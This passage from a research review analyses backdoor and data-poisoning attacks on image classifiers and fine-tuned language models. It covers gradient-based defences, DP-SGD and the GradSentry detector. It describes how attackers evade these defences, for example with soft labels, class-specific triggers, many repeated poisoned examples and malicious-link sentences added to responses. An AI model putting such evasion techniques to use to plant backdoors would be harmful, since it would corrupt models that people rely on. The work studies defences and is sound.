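The gradient measurements in BackdoorBench probably have the same problem. Wu and colleagues trained a network similar to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the Blended attack, which fades a second image into the picture. They varied the share of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger. In every setting, the poisoned gradients had much larger norms than the clean ones, especially in early epochs. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe these figures as norms of the average gradient.

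Wu and colleagues also measured how well the gradients within each group agree. For each parameter, they divided the squared mean of its gradient by the variance across examples. This signal-to-noise ratio was much higher for poisoned examples in every setting. They think the norms are large because the poisoned pictures look very different from one another but the model must give them all the same label. Cancellation among the clean gradients could produce the same result. It would also explain how the average poisoned gradient can remain larger than the clean average after the loss on poisoned examples has fallen below the loss on clean ones, as happens when the Blended trigger is strong.

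The earlier version also reported that poisoned gradients had smaller norms when there were more poisoned examples or the trigger was stronger. This makes sense if the model learns a strong trigger quickly and then has little error left on examples that contain it.

### The angle between clean and poisoned gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared gradient directions for many more kinds of trigger in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 14 attacks. At epochs 10 and 100, they drew one batch of 1,024 clean examples and one of 1,024 poisoned examples, averaged the whole network's gradient over each batch, and converted the cosine between the two averages into an angle. They give angles for 13 of the attacks. The table shows five of these and their baseline without an attack, with cosines calculated from the reported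 angles.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 100 | Cosine, epoch 10 | Cosine, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 72° | 79° | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Blend | Second image faded in | 61° | 73° | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the picture | 62° | 65° | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Reflection | Faint reflection of another image | 55° | 61° | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Composite | Combination of natural features | 40° | 43° | 0.77 | 0.73 |
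| None (clean baseline) | | 31° | 42° | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The other eight attacks ended between 62 and 75 degrees. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoor gradients tend to be orthogonal (perpendicular) to clean ones. They follow earlier work in counting an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal in a deep network. Even by this rule, only BadNets qualifies at epoch 10, and seven of the 13 attacks qualify at epoch 100.

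The rule is also very loose. An angle of 70 degrees has a cosine of 0.34, so a small step along the poisoned gradient would lower the clean loss by about a third as much as an equally long step along the clean gradient. By comparison, two random directions in the parameter space of ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. Gradients aren't random directions, and 70 degrees may be a reasonable threshold for "mostly unrelated" tasks, but it is misleading to call gradients orthogonal when they overlap this much.

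This matters because their theory requires an exact right angle. They model training as two tasks in sequence, the backdoor and then the clean task, and approximate the network by a linear function of its parameters. If the parameters then move exactly perpendicular to the gradient of the network's output on a triggered input, that output doesn't change and the backdoor survives the clean phase. The angles in the table are between two averaged loss gradients at a single moment, while the theorem concerns the angle between each triggered example's output gradient and the total parameter movement over all later training.

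Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether a BadNets backdoor survives training on clean data. They trained on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The angle was 71 degrees after the first phase and 73 after the second, so the backdoor survived without the angle being close to 90 degrees.

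### What the clean baseline means

The angles are hard to interpret without knowing the angle between two clean gradients. Zhang and colleagues include a clean row but don't explain which two batches it compares in the main text or the appendix on their metrics. The row has no attack success rate, so the most natural reading is that it compares two batches of clean examples in a model trained without poison.

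If that is right, random differences between batches alone produce an angle of 42 degrees at epoch 100. The angles measured for poisoned batches include this noise too. If each batch average is the true gradient plus independent noise, and both kinds of batch are equally noisy, dividing a measured cosine by 0.74 roughly estimates the cosine without noise. This gives BadNets a cosine of 0.26, or about 75 degrees instead of 79, and Composite a cosine of 0.99, which is almost exactly the clean direction.

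The angle for BadNets grew by 6 degrees between epochs 10 and 100, but the angle in the clean row grew by 11 degrees over the same period. The growth for BadNets is therefore not evidence that the backdoor separates from the clean task as training goes on.

The measurements also vary more between experiments than the table suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on poisoning rates, the WaNet trigger gave 60 degrees at a rate of 10%. In their experiment on label confidence, the same trigger gave 74 degrees at the same rate with full-confidence labels. For Blend, the two figures are 73 and 79. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Differences of ten degrees between attacks therefore mean little, though the gap between BadNets and Composite is far larger.

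The angle also depends on the network. With BadNets on small convolutional networks, the final angle rose from 60 degrees with four convolutional layers to 76 with eight. Replacing the usual ReLU activation in ResNet-18 with the smoother Softplus reduced the BadNets angle to 38 degrees at epoch 10 and 47 at epoch 100, with attack success of at least 99% at both. Zhang and colleagues give no clean baseline for Softplus, so the smaller angle doesn't prove that the backdoor became harder to distinguish. Because the angle varies with the network, a fixed threshold in degrees won't carry over from one network to another.

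### Triggers made of natural features

The Composite attack uses a combination of ordinary features as its trigger. For example, the attacker could label pictures that show both a cat and a truck as "ship". The model already needs cat and truck features for its normal task, so the backdoor can reuse them, and the model only has to learn to link the combination to "ship".

This helps to explain why the angle for Composite matches the clean baseline. Last-layer gradients align when both their errors and their features align, and Composite examples activate much the same features as clean pictures. Their false labels should still cause a conflict at the start of training, with a negative cosine, but this is a prediction because Zhang and colleagues did not measure the first few epochs. By epoch 10, the attack already succeeded 93% of the time, so the model had mostly resolved that conflict,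 and the remaining errors pointed towards the target label, as they do for clean pictures of that class. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low angle to the shared features alone.

The Composite attack is the strongest evidence here that backdoor gradients don't always point in an unusual direction. It reached 94% attack success with an average gradient about as close to the clean one as the baseline was. Its success rate was only slightly lower than that of most other attacks, which reached 99% or 100%, and its clean accuracy was 92.5%, against 93.8% for a model trained without an attack. The experiment measured only the direction of the average gradient. Composite gradients could still be unusually long, or differ noticeably from the gradients of clean examples with the same label.

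An attacker can also reduce the angle without changing the trigger. One way is to make the backdoor work on only one class, so that the trigger makes the model label a cat as a frog, for example, but has no effect on a truck. Zhang and colleagues did this by training the model to ignore the trigger on every other class. For three triggers and three pairs of classes, the angles fell to between 47 and 53 degrees. The attack succeeded on 89% to 96% of pictures in the chosen class and on fewer than 4% of other pictures. The model has to recognise the cat as well as the trigger, so the backdoor depends partly on features that the clean task also uses.

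Another method is to soften the labels of the poisoned examples so that the model learns the target label with less confidence. At the lowest setting, the model gave triggered pictures the target label with 68% confidence instead of 99%. The angle fell from 79 degrees to 66 for the patch trigger, from 79 to 63 for Blend, and from 74 to 67 for WaNet. Attack success stayed at 99% or higher because an attack counts as successful whenever the target label is the model's top prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confident labels lead the model to rely on simple shortcuts, while softer ones lead it to use more complex features. They don't test that explanation separately.

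An attacker who controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor better by penalizing neuron activations that differ from those of a clean model, which someone who only supplies poisoned data can't do. At the heaviest penalty Zhang and colleagues used, the Blend angle was 59 degrees and the WaNet angle 56, and both attacks still succeeded on nearly every triggered picture.

### Low angles and existing defences

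Zhang and colleagues also tested 12 defences and argue that attacks with low angles are harder to stop. The results show whether the angle predicts how hard a backdoor is to remove, but they provide little evidence of how well a gradient detector would work, because none of the defences looks for unusual gradient angles.

The next table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after each of four removal methods. Fine-pruning and ANP remove suspicious neurons, NAD retrains the model to match a teacher model's attention patterns, and SEAM makes the model unlearn the backdoor. Among the attacks, SIG overlays a wave pattern, Lira adds nearly invisible noise, and Instagram applies a photo filter.

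| Attack | Angle, epoch 100 | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Lira | 73° | 60% | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| SIG | 72° | 79% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| WaNet | 65° | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Instagram | 62° | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Reflection | 61° | 100% | 99% | 94% | 27% |
| Composite | 43° | 91% | 94% | 95% | 52% |

The two attacks with the lowest angles, Reflection and Composite, survived best overall, which supports the argument. But Instagram's angle is only about one degree above Reflection's, and all four methods removed it almost completely. Fine-pruning and NAD also failed badly against Lira and SIG, whose angles are above 70 degrees. The angle alone is a poor predictor of survival, and Reflection must have some other property that protects it. Zhang and colleagues also measured how linearly the backdoor's neurons respond to changes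 in their input, but this doesn't explain the difference between Reflection and Instagram either, since Reflection scored slightly higher.

Seven of the other defences try to detect an attack. Three examine a finished model for signs of a backdoor, and four search the training data for poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, all seven missed Reflection. Zhang and colleagues write that Composite also withstood every defence, but in their results Spectre, which looks for statistical outliers in the network's internal features, found 80% of the Composite examples while wrongly flagging 6.6% of the clean ones. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, two of the three model detectors also flagged the Composite model. The twelfth defence, a classifier that looks for backdoors in a model's weights, was tested on only three triggers, which did not include Composite.

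### How quickly a model learns the trigger

Hong and colleagues saw the gap between poisoned and clean gradients shrink during training, while Zhang and colleagues found that the angles between them were mostly larger at epoch 100 than at epoch 10. These results are compatible because a poisoned gradient can shrink almost to nothing and still point in a different direction from the clean ones. Hong and colleagues also introduced the square after the network had learned the clean task, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on clean and poisoned data together from the start.

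At the first measurement, at epoch 10, all 13 attacks already had success rates of at least 93%, while clean accuracy was between 68% and 82% and had yet to rise above 90%. The angles therefore describe backdoors that the model had largely learned. If triggered pictures first cause a conflict and the model only later learns the trigger as a separate feature, the conflict would have ended in most of these models before the first measurement.

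In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the loss through those early epochs. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. In all nine cases, the average loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. After that, the largest gradients would mostly come from clean images the model had not yet learned.

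Anti-Backdoor Learning instead treats the examples with the lowest loss as suspicious. Low loss alone is a weak signal, because the model soon fits many clean pictures well too. When Li and colleagues picked out the 1% of examples with the lowest loss at epoch 20 under the BadNets attack, only 26% of them were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

To widen the gap, they changed the loss function for the first 20 epochs:

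$$L = \text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set at 0.5. While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, which corresponds to 61% confidence in the given label, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples hovers around the threshold, while the loss on poisoned examples falls fast enough to pass below it. With this change, all 500 examples picked out on CIFAR-10 were poisoned, and the method was equally precise on GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet.

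Training then continues normally for 60 epochs to restore clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, it raises the loss on the 500 isolated examples so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target label. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 8%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence. The Composite attack was the hardest to remove and still succeeded 30% of the time.

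Li and colleagues argue that fast learning is a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need many more poisoned examples. Other experiments support this. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that the share of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model determine how well a backdoor succeeds. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer branch also learned triggers early in training.

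Wu and colleagues found an exception in their 2024 benchmark. They confirmed that models learn Blended and SIG quickly in most settings, and that the loss drops faster with stronger triggers and higher poisoning rates. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly than on clean ones, yet the attack success rate still ended up high. They suspect that data augmentation, which randomly alters pictures during training, disrupted BadNets' small patch. Li and colleagues had trained their attacked models without augmentation, which may be why those models learned BadNets so quickly. If so, this very common training practice can remove the early drop in loss without removing the backdoor.

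Wu and colleagues also found that Anti-Backdoor Learning can fail completely at a lower poisoning rate. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that adds a trigger but keeps the correct labels. All 500 isolated examples were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%, which left the unlearning stage with no poisoned examples to work on.

Even the success at 10% is less impressive than it looks, because at that rate every picture in the target class carries the trigger. An attack that keeps correct labels can only use pictures from the target class, and each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. A method that picked any 500 pictures from that class would therefore also score 100%. Li and colleagues had reported much better results at low rates. In their tests with 1% of the data poisoned, the defence cut the success of an attack of this type from 54% to zero.

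Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to keep the loss on poisoned examples high to avoid the threshold. In 2021 they knew of no way to do this without control over the training procedure, and they left the question open.

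## Clipping and noise as a test of the gradient explanation

Measurements taken during ordinary training can show that poisoned gradients differ from clean ones, but not that the difference causes the backdoor. Changing the gradients can test this. If a model learns a backdoor because a few gradients are unusually long, shortening them should weaken the backdoor. Hong and colleagues tried this with a training algorithm that other researchers had designed to protect privacy.

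### How differentially private training works

The algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), makes it hard to tell from a finished model whether any one example was in the training data. Companies use it for that purpose. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) mentions VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy, and Opacus, Meta's open-source implementation of DP-SGD.

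At each step, the trainer draws a random batch of about $B$ examples and computes the gradient $g_i$ of each one separately. It then clips them, which means shortening any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$ without changing its direction. Finally, it adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, divides by $B$ and takes an ordinary step:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/C)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

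The noise is proportional to $C$ because adding or removing one example can change the sum by at most $C$. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ determines how strong the privacy guarantee is, and the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ measures that strength. Adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

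Hong and colleagues use the term gradient shaping for any method that reduces the differences in size and direction between poisoned and clean gradients before the model learns from them. They used DP-SGD, an existing method that could do this, and chose $C$ and $\sigma$ without regard to privacy. Clipping limits only the size of a gradient, so any change in direction comes from the noise. Clipping also has no effect on a gradient already shorter than $C$, so it can't reduce the influence of poisoned examples whose gradients have become short because the model has learned the trigger.

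### A single poisoned example

They first tested attacks that use one poisoned example to change the prediction for one chosen test example, the target. The attacker takes a test example from a different class, alters it slightly so that the model represents it much like the target, and adds it to the training set with its correct label. After retraining on it, the model may give the target the same label.

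On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 categories, the attack worked on 46.6% of targets under ordinary training and on 9.3% with gradients clipped to 0.1. On FashionMNIST, the success rate was 1.3% with gradients clipped to 1.0. On CIFAR-10, clipping to 0.1 reduced success from 50% to 21%, but the model also lost 48% of its accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about poisoned gradients in particular, because a model that loses that much accuracy has learned less of everything.

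Hong and colleagues also tracked the gradients for one Purchase-100 target on which the attack succeeded under ordinary training and failed under DP-SGD. The ratio of the poisoned norm to the clean norm averaged 7.46 under ordinary training and 1.14 under DP-SGD. This fits the explanation, but the DP-SGD run used a clipping limit of 4.0 with some noise, not the limit of 0.1 that produced the 9.3% success rate. They also don't say whether they measured the gradients before or after clipping. If they measured them after, clipping itself would account for part of the drop in the ratio.

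Their experiments on the stages of training are harder to reconcile with the explanation. They first trained the model on clean data and then re-trained it on data that included the poison, trying DP-SGD at either stage or both. All the DP-SGD runs in this table used a clipping limit of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01 on Purchase-100.

| Training on clean data | Re-training with the poison | Attack success |
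|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.6% |
| Ordinary | DP-SGD | 17.8% |
| DP-SGD | Ordinary | 16.7% |
| DP-SGD | DP-SGD | 9.0% |

In the third row, nothing limited the poisoned gradient, yet the attack was as weak as in the second row. Hong and colleagues suggest that private training produces a model that is more confident near its decision boundary, so changing a prediction takes more updating. Whatever the reason, much of the protection comes from the starting model rather than from shortening the poisoned gradient.

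### How numbers replace magnitude

Clipping was much less effective against an attacker who could add several poisoned examples. On Purchase-100, such an attacker succeeded on at least 94.7% of targets at every clipping limit. As the limit fell from 8.0 to 0.1, the average number of poisoned examples needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43.

Simple arithmetic shows why. If a batch of $B$ contains $k$ poisoned examples and no gradient is longer than $C$, their combined contribution to the average is limited to

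$$\left\|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar g_i\right\| \le \frac{kC}{B}$$

The contribution reaches this limit when all $k$ gradients have length $C$ and point the same way. Suppose the batch size is 100 and one poisoned gradient has length 5. It contributes 0.05 to the average without clipping, and 0.005 if it is clipped to length 0.5. Ten such clipped gradients pointing the same way contribute 0.05 in total, so an attacker can offset a tenfold reduction in length with ten times as many poisoned examples.

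Poisoned examples can also have a disproportionate influence, because their gradients cancel less than clean ones do. Suppose a batch has 95 clean gradients with an average pairwise cosine of 0.01 and five poisoned gradients with an average pairwise cosine of 0.64, all of length 0.5 after clipping. The clean gradients contribute a vector of length 0.068 to the batch average, and the poisoned ones contribute a vector of length 0.021. The poisoned examples make up 5% of the batch, but their contribution is nearly a third as large as that of the clean examples.

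Noise can hide a single poisoned example much better than a large group. In any fixed direction, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of $\sigma C/B$. It is random, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the pull of the poisoned examples can add up at every step. After $E$ passes through $n$ examples, the largest possible pull of $K$ poisoned examples, divided by the typical noise in the same direction, is

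$$\frac{K}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{EB}{n}}$$

With 60,000 examples, batches of 100, 20 passes and $\sigma = 1$, this ratio is 0.18 for one poisoned example and about 110 for 600. Enough noise to mask 600 consistent examples would usually ruin the model. Hong and colleagues saw this on Purchase-100 with a linear model and a noise multiplier of 0.4. The attack succeeded only 7.1% of the time and needed 27.5 poisoned examples on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. They point out that clean gradients shrink as the model learns while the noise stays the same size.

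In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) tested clipping and privacy separately. Their attacker replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of a target, a handwritten 3 or 5. At three of the four clipping limits they tried, clipping without noise left the target's loss lower than ordinary training did in 45% to 60% of cases. At the tightest limit, it did so in fewer than a quarter of cases. A private training method that adds noise without clipping gradients left the loss higher in at least three quarters of cases. This shows that a privacy guarantee is not enough to make a model more accurate on the attacker's target. It doesn't prove that noise helps the poison, because the measure includes damage from the noise itself.

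### The attack that clipping failed to stop

Hong and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to lower a linear classifier's overall accuracy in telling dresses from coats. In both, the attacker added 4,320 poisoned examples to 10,800 clean ones. Against the weaker attack, which used random wrong labels, clipping to 4.0 cut the relative accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%, and the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient norms fell from 2.53 to 2.22.

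The same clipping limit did not reduce the accuracy loss from the stronger attack, which optimises its poisoned examples, and the ratio rose from 2.50 to 3.65. The ratio rises when poisoned gradients become larger relative to clean ones, so the increase does not support Hong and colleagues' interpretation that the poisoned gradients had become smaller and so had less influence.

Both kinds of gradient may have shrunk, the clean ones more, but that would not have helped either. They trained this model with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels any shrinkage common to all of them. The relative size of the two kinds still matters, and it moved in the attacker's favour. The accuracy results don't support their interpretation either. With a limit of 2.0, the model lost 21.7% of its accuracy, compared with 17.8% without clipping.

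Their later analysis of the poisoned examples explains the failure better. Of the 4,320, 3,970 were copies of a single coat picture, and the rest were copies of two dress pictures. Identical examples have identical gradients, which add up without cancelling. An average batch of 300 held about 79 copies of the coat, which could contribute up to $79C/300$, or $0.26C$, to the average gradient in a single direction. Clipping can't remove an advantage that comes from repetition. Hong and colleagues call these poisoned examples unrealistic, and a defender could find thousands of duplicates without looking at gradients. But a backdoor also relies on many examples that share a pattern, even if the rest of each picture differs.

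### Tests on trigger backdoors

None of these attacks was a trigger backdoor. Hong and colleagues measured gradients for the white-square backdoor but did not test whether DP-SGD would stop it, so their interventions are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) provides more direct evidence. It uses poisoning to measure how much a private model reveals about its training data. If an auditor can easily tell whether the poisoned examples were included, the model's true $\varepsilon$ must be large. Clipping alone made a basic backdoor's effect hard to detect on FashionMNIST. When training used clipping but no noise, theory set no upper limit on $\varepsilon$, yet the backdoor could establish only that $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.11.

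They explain this with logistic regression, where the gradient is the error multiplied by the input. Ordinary poisoning attacks aim for a large error, and doubling the error halves the number of poisoned examples needed. Clipping breaks that relationship, which supports the view that gradient size matters, at least for attacks that depend on large gradients.

In *HaS-Nets*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) tested a backdoor that depends less on large gradients. They added a trigger to 600 FashionMNIST pictures and trained a small fully connected network with a clipping limit of 4.0 and a little noise. The attack success rate was 10% to 20% with ordinary labels and 63% with softened labels. Ali and colleagues think softened labels produce smaller gradients, which clipping affects less.

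The last-layer formula supports this only in part. If a model is 99% sure that the triggered sandal is a sandal, a label that gives "coat" 40% and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes produces an error norm of 1.02, compared with 1.41 for a full-confidence label. The gradient is only about 28% shorter at first, although the gap widens as the model learns. At that early stage, the clipping threshold would have to fall in the narrow range between the two gradient lengths to shorten one and leave the other unchanged.

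Ali and colleagues also found that success varied widely from epoch to epoch in this network, and that the result reversed in a convolutional network, where full-confidence labels worked better. They suggest that noise disrupts small gradients more than large ones. So softening labels is not a reliable way around DP-SGD, but poisoning more of the data may be. In the convolutional network, heavy noise stopped the attack when 1% of the data was poisoned, but at 3% the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time.

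All of these attackers control only data. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), clipping and noise stopped a backdoor made by poisoning 1% of an ImageNet training set, but not one made by an attacker who controlled the loss computation. The second backdoor worked 99% of the time.

### Recent results on language models

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD against a trigger backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned small added matrices and a classification layer to label 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. The trigger was a meaningless word inserted at a random position. They repeated each experiment five times.

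| Poisoned texts | Attack success, ordinary training | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 8$ | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated a backdoor based on 67 poisoned texts, halved the success of one based on 673, and had almost no effect on one based on 3,367. Waheed and colleagues reason that 67 examples are outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, while 3,367 form a group with a shared gradient direction that per-example limits don't constrain. We would expect this from the $kC/B$ bound, but they did not measure the gradients.

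The looser privacy budget protected almost as well as the stricter one and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with up to 7.6 for the stricter one. This suggests that clipping provides much of the protection, but confirming it would require a run with clipping and no noise.

Waheed and colleagues compare this pattern to a theoretical limit from Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning Against Differentially-Private Learners*. If changing one example can alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, changing $k$ examples can alter it by about $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker adds more. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a backdoor that would succeed 1% of the time by chance, five poisoned examples raise the upper limit on its success rate to 148%, which is above 100% and so rules out nothing. The guarantee therefore can't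 explain why DP-SGD worked against 67 poisoned examples, and it doesn't ensure that a better-designed set of 67 would fail.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter guarantees for models trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The method trains many models with random noise, adds noise to the test picture, and takes the most common prediction. It can then prove that a prediction would stay the same even if an attacker changed a limited number of training examples and slightly altered the test picture.

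These guarantees reduce accuracy and cover only small triggers. In one experiment, the guarantee covers changes to the test picture of Euclidean length up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 1, so the guarantee would not cover even the smallest white square that Hong and colleagues used.

DP-SGD currently offers useful but unproven protection when an attacker can poison perhaps one example in a thousand, and much less protection at one in a hundred. A filter can do better against simple word triggers. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, which deletes words that look out of place to a language model. It kept attack success between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poisoning rate and lowered accuracy by about two points. Such a filter depends on the trigger being an odd word, while DP-SGD makes no assumption about what the trigger looks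 like.

Noise may also make poisoned examples harder to find. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) raises this concern for federated learning, where the noise that weakens a backdoor may also hide the statistical signs of a poisoned update.

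## Finding poisoned examples by their gradients in language-model fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Fine-tuning usually trains on pairs of a prompt and a response, and the loss combines the cross-entropy of every token in the response. The last layer gives a score to each token in the vocabulary, so the last-layer formula for image classifiers applies once per token. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient is the sum

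$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - y_t)\,h_t^\top$$

Here $p_t - y_t$ is the error vector at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the feature vector. If the trainer averages the loss over tokens, the sum is divided by $T$. Llama-2-7B, the open-weight model used in most of the experiments below, has 32,000 × 4,096 weights in this layer, or 131 million, and nearly seven billion in total.

The attacker's target also changes from a class label to a whole response. In several of these experiments, the attacker leaves the correct answer in place and adds a sentence telling the user to click a malicious link.

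The raw norm is a poor summary of such a gradient because it depends on the length of the response. *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, found that gradients averaged over tokens have much smaller norms for long responses. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the norm falls roughly as $1/\ln T$, where $T$ is the response length in tokens, and *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found the same negative correlation between length and norm throughout the fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B. Under the $1/\ln T$ trend, lengthening a response from 5 tokens to 17 would cut the norm by about 43%. A poisoned example with an added sentence could therefore have a smaller gradient than a clean one because its response is longer.

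Cosine similarity to the average gradient would not single out a poisoned example whose gradient is perpendicular to that average, because instructions vary so much that a typical clean example's gradient is nearly perpendicular too. *DeGMatch* (2026) compared the gradients of 4,000 instruction-tuning examples with their average and found a mean cosine of −0.02, compared with 0.40 for short mathematical solutions.

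### How GradSentry scores an example

*GradSentry* looks at the internal structure of each gradient instead. The last-layer gradient of one example is a matrix with a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each feature. To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns. For Llama-2-7B, that leaves 4,000 rows, which may not include those for the tokens in the response.

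The next step is to write the matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, using a singular value decomposition. Each has the same form as a single token's term in the gradient, an error vector times a feature vector, and its size is its singular value $\sigma_j$. The gradient changes the layer in essentially one way if one singular value is much larger than the rest, and in many unrelated ways if many are about equal.

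GradSentry takes the $k = 16$ largest singular values, divides each by their total to get shares $q_j$, and computes the normalised spectral entropy:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \ln q_j$$

The result is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero and 1 if all $k$ are equal. Two spectra with $k = 4$ show the difference.

| Singular values | Shares | Norm of the gradient | Normalised entropy |
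|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 9.0 | 0.428 / 1.386 = 0.31 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 5.5 | 1.280 / 1.386 = 0.92 |

The second gradient is shorter but has three times the entropy. Multiplying all of a gradient's singular values by the same positive number doesn't change its entropy, so clipping the gradient doesn't change its score.

GradSentry flags examples with high entropy. To set the threshold, it fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores in the dataset and finds the lowest point between two peaks, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. An example's score depends only on that example and the model, but whether GradSentry discards it also depends on the rest of the dataset.

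### Detection rates and false positives

GradSentry was tested on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, with 10% of each dataset poisoned. The four kinds of trigger were rare letter strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence, two words placed in different parts of the prompt, and rewriting the prompt in the style of the Bible. Each trigger was meant to make the model output the malicious-link sentence. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 50% to 99.5% of triggered prompts. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero.

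False positives varied by dataset. The reported scores imply that GradSentry discarded at most 27 of about 4,500 clean examples on three of the datasets. On the fourth, WebQA, it discarded roughly 250 to 300 of 3,061, or 8% to 10%. That is tolerable when 340 examples are poisoned, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, only 34 would be poisoned. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, about nine in ten discarded examples would then be clean. GradSentry found all the poisoned examples in tests with poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

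The pattern also appeared in six other models with six to nine billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Mistral, though the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. The fallback of 0.7 would therefore discard too many clean examples for some models.

The choice of layer matters more. In most of the middle-layer modules tested, the automatic threshold flagged nearly every example, clean or poisoned. A better threshold would have worked well in some of these modules, but even the best threshold gave poor results in the first layer. This makes sense if the detector is responding to the unusual output. We might expect an unusual input to produce its most distinctive gradient in the first layer instead.

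The developers tested the method only on supervised fine-tuning, and they note that computing per-example gradients can take a lot of memory. The method also needs the training data, so it can't check a finished model.

### Why should poisoned examples have higher entropy?

GradSentry argues that clean examples reinforce directions the model already uses, while a poisoned example spreads its gradient over more directions because it must both preserve normal behaviour and link the trigger to the malicious response. But the gradient of one example reflects only the tokens in that example's response, with no separate term for preserving normal behaviour.

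Response length offers a simpler explanation. A sum of $T$ rank-one matrices has at most $T$ nonzero singular values, so its normalised entropy can't exceed $\ln T/\ln 16$. Clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens, which gives a limit of 0.58. At eight tokens the limit is 0.75, close to the best thresholds on three of the datasets. The malicious sentence adds roughly a dozen tokens, enough to raise the limit to 1. If the loss covers only the response, most clean answers are too short to be flagged, whatever they contain.

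This would also explain why four very different triggers gave almost identical results, since all four were paired with the same long addition to the response. Nobody has tested the explanation, and it would be much weaker if the loss also covered the prompt, which has dozens or hundreds of tokens. Comparing poisoned examples with clean ones of the same response length would help test it.

A backdoor can be a simple shortcut even if each poisoned example's gradient has high entropy. A rule that always produces the same output should be easy to learn, and image models do often learn triggers early. Entropy measures the spread within one example's gradient, while the speed of learning depends on how closely gradients align across examples. If 500 responses end in the same sentence, each gradient may spread over a dozen directions, one for each added token, but they are largely the same dozen.

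### Clustering gradients or reading the responses

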